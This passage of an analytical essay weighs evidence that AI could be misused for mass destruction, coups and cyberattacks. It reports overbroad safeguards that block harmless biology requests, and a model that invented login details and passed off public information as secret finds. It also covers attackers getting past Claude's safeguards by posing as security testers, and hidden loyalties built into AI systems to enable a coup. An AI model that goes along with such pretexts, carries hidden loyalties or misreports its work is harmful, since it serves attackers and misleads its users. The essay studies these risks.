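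Before collecting data, the researchers predicted a link with psychopathy. That link was weak and disappeared when they adjusted their statistical model, so they tried Machiavellianism instead and clearly labelled this analysis exploratory. The new model fitted the data better, but a result found this way needs confirmation with new participants.

Laakasuo and colleagues overstate their results when they say that these substantiate the concern that antisocial people could adopt uploading disproportionately. The scientist in the story harms nobody else, and someone who manipulates people may just care less about what a stranger does with his own body. The approval score does not measure whether participants wanted to upload themselves, or what they would do with power over another person's upload. Someone could steal or torture an upload without approving of uploading. Researchers could ask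 people directly what they would do with a copy of someone else, though those with the worst intentions would have good reason to lie.

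## Arguments and evidence that superintelligent machines could be misused

A ruler who wanted an army of copied minds would first need a working upload. An obedient superintelligence could give a malicious person similar power without an upload. AI agents that act without authorization are a different problem from misuse, because their users did not want the harm that results.

### Mass destruction by small groups

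In 1998 Kurzweil gave Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* to read before publication, and it alarmed him. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy argued that the weapons of the 20th century had been hard to make. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large programmes. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to need none of these, so that individuals could cause enormous harm with knowledge alone. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also warned that the products of these technologies, unlike bombs, might copy themselves.

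The argument depends on how many people are able to attack. Suppose one person in a million would release a deadly germ if they could. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill, the expected number who would release one is 0.01. If AI gave the same skill to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applied similar reasoning to AI that might exist within five years. AI systems can do some tasks more cheaply than people, and anyone with more computers can run more copies. AI systems also let an attacker stay anonymous and far from the victim. Brundage and colleagues therefore expected more people to carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. For example, a fraudster who spends $50 of labour on a personalised message with a 3% chance of earning $1,000 can expect to take in only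 $30, so the fraud isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the fraud becomes profitable.

Joy doubted that defences would work, because he thought shields against such technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research, as the United States had given up biological weapons before the 1972 convention that banned them. That example is weaker than he suggested, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. A reply to Joy in *The Invisible Future* compares him to Einstein, whose 1939 letter to President Roosevelt called for "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action". But fear of misuse can also speed up a technology, as Einstein's letter urged faster research on uranium because he feared Germany would build a bomb first.

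Joy thought a nanotechnology breakthrough that would let machines assemble almost anything from molecules was "quite likely" within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. His argument about biology doesn't depend on that breakthrough, though it does assume that knowledge is the main thing an attacker lacks.

### Seizing power with obedient machines

Joy also quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that described nearly the opposite danger. Kaczynski wrote that if people kept control of intelligent machines, a tiny elite would control the largest systems and no longer need anyone else's work.

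Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed a similar idea in much more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI, like Shulman's loyal uploads, could replace people who might refuse to help with a coup. If a plot needs 100 people, any of whom could wreck it, and each has a 95% chance of cooperating, the chance that all cooperate is about 0.6%. If AI does most of their work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 77%.

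Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that a government or army later relies on.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at things like hacking, planning or designing weapons.

This danger remains even if machines are obedient. Much research on AI safety tries to make systems do what their developers or users intend. If it succeeds, people will have less reason to fear machines with aims of their own, but plotters will also have more reliable tools. Brundage and colleagues made the same point about advanced systems with a "just add your own goals" property.

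Developers can train a machine to refuse harmful requests, and Davidson and his co-authors want developers to rule out help with coups. But somebody has to decide what the machine refuses, and whoever controls the training can change the rules. A machine that obeys its users can help criminals, one that obeys a company can help its executives, and one that obeys a government can help a dictator. Davidson and his co-authors therefore also want outsiders to inspect models for hidden loyalties, and several independent groups to have access to the most powerful systems.

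Plotters would face difficulties too. They would have to trust the AI almost completely, because they would have few human helpers to check its work. Rivals with equally good AI could also resist them, so the danger is greatest if one group gets far ahead. At METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, a six-month lead amounts to less than one doubling of the time horizon. If AI made research ten times faster, six months would contain more than eight doublings. The argument that AI could enable a coup is therefore much stronger if something like Good's intelligence explosion happens.

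### Malevolent leaders

If fewer people can stop a leader, the leader's character matters more. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on people who score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. It argues that such people often seek power and may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders. It gives Hitler, Mao and Stalin as examples.

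So far, no dictator has ruled beyond his own death. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AGI and mind uploading, which might let such a dictator rule forever with nobody left to restrain him. Ruling forever would require much more than ordinary misuse of AI, because he would have to defeat every rival and control the technology permanently.

Althaus and Baumann's historical evidence is suggestive at best. Historians look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm, and war, ideology or weak institutions may explain the harm better than personality does. Althaus and Baumann themselves call the evidence that malevolent leaders increase broader risks, such as great-power war, "fairly weak". But their argument depends only on the modest assumption that a sadist with unchecked power is more dangerous than an ordinary person with the same power.

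Althaus and Baumann's main proposal, a test for malevolence that people can't cheat, could flag far more harmless people than malevolent ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates for powerful jobs are highly malevolent, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag nine malevolent people and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15% of those flagged would be malevolent. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that a government could also use such a test to discredit its opponents. Limits on what any leader can do with AI would work without anyone having to diagnose the leader.

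### The misuse predicted in 2018

In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They described a range of possible misuses, some of which have since happened.

| Misuse described in 2018 | What has happened | Within five years? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a person's voice | In 2019 an insurer said fraudsters had used a synthetic voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company | Yes |
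| Faking a video of a national leader | In 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender | Yes |
| Using automated surveillance to suppress dissent | Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang used software that flagged people for investigation | Already in use in 2018 |
| Posing as someone else in a video call | In 2024 the engineering company Arup lost about $25 million after fraudsters impersonated an employee's colleagues | No, about a year late |
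| Automating much of a hacking campaign | Anthropic reported a case in November 2025 | No, more than two years late |
| Terrorists using autonomous robots or drone swarms | No well-documented case | No |

This is a fairly good record, but it can't be given a Brier score because Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities. They also said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and some of the misuses were already happening on a small scale. They cited a survey that is easier to judge, in which 62% of respondents at a computer security conference in 2017 expected AI-based attacks within 12 months. The voice fraud happened in 2019, so the respondents' forecast was probably too early, although attackers may have used AI before then without anyone noticing.

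The predictions about digital and political misuse were more accurate than those about physical attacks. Copying software costs almost nothing, while a terrorist who wants to use a drone swarm has to buy, arm and transport the drones. Even when an attack is carried out, it may do little damage. The fake surrender video, for example, was crude, and viewers quickly recognised it as false.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

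The hacking case is the closest to what people fear from more capable machines. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. According to Anthropic, people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did 80–90% of the work. The attackers evaded Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be security testers.

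Outside researchers doubted that Claude had been so independent. Several complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other security teams would need to check the story or look for the same attackers. Some found it hard to believe that the attackers had got so much more out of the model than legitimate users could. LeCun suggested that Anthropic was frightening people to win regulation that would hurt its open-source competitors. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

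The 80–90% figure probably doesn't measure the human labour saved, since some of Claude's steps may have been trivial or useless. If it did, the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. Anthropic's account is better evidence that attackers used Claude and got past its safeguards, which is embarrassing for a company to admit, than that Claude worked almost alone. Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing and close their accounts because they were using its servers. It could not have done this if they had run a freely downloadable model on their own computers.

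### What AI adds to biological expertise

A biology experiment directly tested Joy's assumption that knowledge is enough. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of practical laboratory tasks with or without help from language models. Both groups could use the internet. They had similarly little previous laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 30.

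Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core task, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about nine percentage points or raising it by about six. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but the models could still have doubled a very low success rate.

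Novices gained much more on biology problems they could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised their accuracy from roughly 5% to over 17%, multiplying their odds of a correct answer by about four. On a set of long virology questions, however, people with AI did no better than people with ordinary internet access. Together the two experiments suggest that AI can supply answers more easily than practical skill.

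In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for its model Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic treated the model as capable of helping with known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

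The trial's result and Anthropic's statement can both be right, because they concern different people and different models. A novice may fail for lack of laboratory skill even with perfect advice, while a well-resourced group may already have skilled staff and equipment and lack only a solution to a difficult problem. Suppose a project needs both a correct design and competent laboratory work, and AI raises the chance of a correct design from 20% to 60%. For a novice with a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work properly, the overall chance of success rises from 1% to 3%. For a team with an 80% chance, it rises from 16% to 48%. A trial with 153 people would almost certainly not detect the novice's gain of two percentage points.

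Hong and colleagues' evidence is stronger than Anthropic's because they ran a controlled experiment, whereas Anthropic's statement is a company's judgement about its own product. Anthropic may be cautious because it would share the blame for an attack, and it may benefit if customers think its model is exceptionally powerful. Still, the trial is not a reason to dismiss Anthropic's warning, since Mythos 5 came out about a year after the models that the novices used.

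### The balance between attack and defence

Defenders can use AI too. Software that finds security flaws helps a company fix them as much as it helps a criminal exploit them, and the company can search its own code before anyone else sees it. Large providers can also protect millions of people at once. If a better spam filter cut the success rate of the fraudulent message that costs $1 from 3% to 0.05%, the expected takings would fall to 50 cents, less than the cost of the message.

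However, the benefits are uneven. Brundage and colleagues describe a scenario in which new tools for finding flaws first make large companies and parts of some governments safer. A year or two later, criminals use the same tools against old phones and household devices that their owners have not updated. Finding a flaw first helps only if someone repairs it before an attacker exploits it, and nobody may be responsible for repairing a ten-year-old camera. Small businesses and individuals are in the worst position because they can't afford specialised protection. Brundage and colleagues considered facilities that hold weapons of mass destruction the least likely targets, because governments have more money and more to lose.

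Defence is harder outside computers. No update can make people immune to manipulation. An attacker with a drone can choose any crowded place, while defenders would have to protect all of them. A new disease could spread while manufacturers were still making a vaccine, even if AI had designed one in a day. Brundage and colleagues did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, and events since 2018 have not settled the question. The answer probably depends on the kind of attack.

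### Restricting access

Companies can limit who uses their most capable models, an idea that Brundage and colleagues proposed for study in 2018. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model that the company releases in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and computer security, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, the company first offered the earlier Mythos 5 only to selected partners.

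Such safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic admitted in its announcement of Fable 5 that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes stopped harmless requests. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions made the system switch to a weaker model. A vaccine researcher may need some of the same information as someone planning an attack, so a filter that stops nearly all attackers will probably also stop many researchers.

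Restrictions fail if someone steals the model, downloads an equally capable one elsewhere, or deceives the company, as the attackers did in 2025. They are most useful while few organisations can build such a system. If others catch up within a year, the restriction gives defenders up to a year to repair software and prepare other defences.

Restricting access to superintelligence would keep it from would-be terrorists, but it also makes a coup easier, because a single company or government could gain the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear. A reasonable compromise would keep the most dangerous abilities away from the public while making sure that no single group controls them. For example, courts, legislatures and rival companies could each have their own access to powerful AI, and a company could require several people in different organisations to approve any change to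 a model's rules. This would be slower and more expensive than letting one group decide, and it would give thieves more places to steal the model from.

### From current models to superintelligence

The espionage case is more informative about superintelligence than the novices' failure in the laboratory. If a current model helps attackers, a stronger one without safeguards could probably help them at least as much, unless defences improve. A stronger model might also succeed where a current one fails. For example, a superintelligence might watch a novice through a camera and correct each mistake, or direct robots so that the novice's skill no longer mattered.

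Criminals and governments have been quick to use AI for fraud, propaganda, surveillance and espionage, which is good evidence that some people would try to misuse a superintelligence. These cases provide hardly any evidence about whether a small group could use one to take over a country. Nobody has tried it with a machine that can replace an army or a civil service, and a safe experiment would have to leave out most of what makes a coup succeed or fail, such as whether soldiers obey and crowds resist.

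Some obstacles to misuse would remain however intelligent the machine was. Making weapons requires materials, equipment and time, and governments can watch for suspicious purchases. For example, they could require companies that make DNA to order to check who the customer is and what the DNA does. A superintelligence might design something dangerous that would pass the usual checks, so the companies would need AI about as capable as the attacker's to screen orders.
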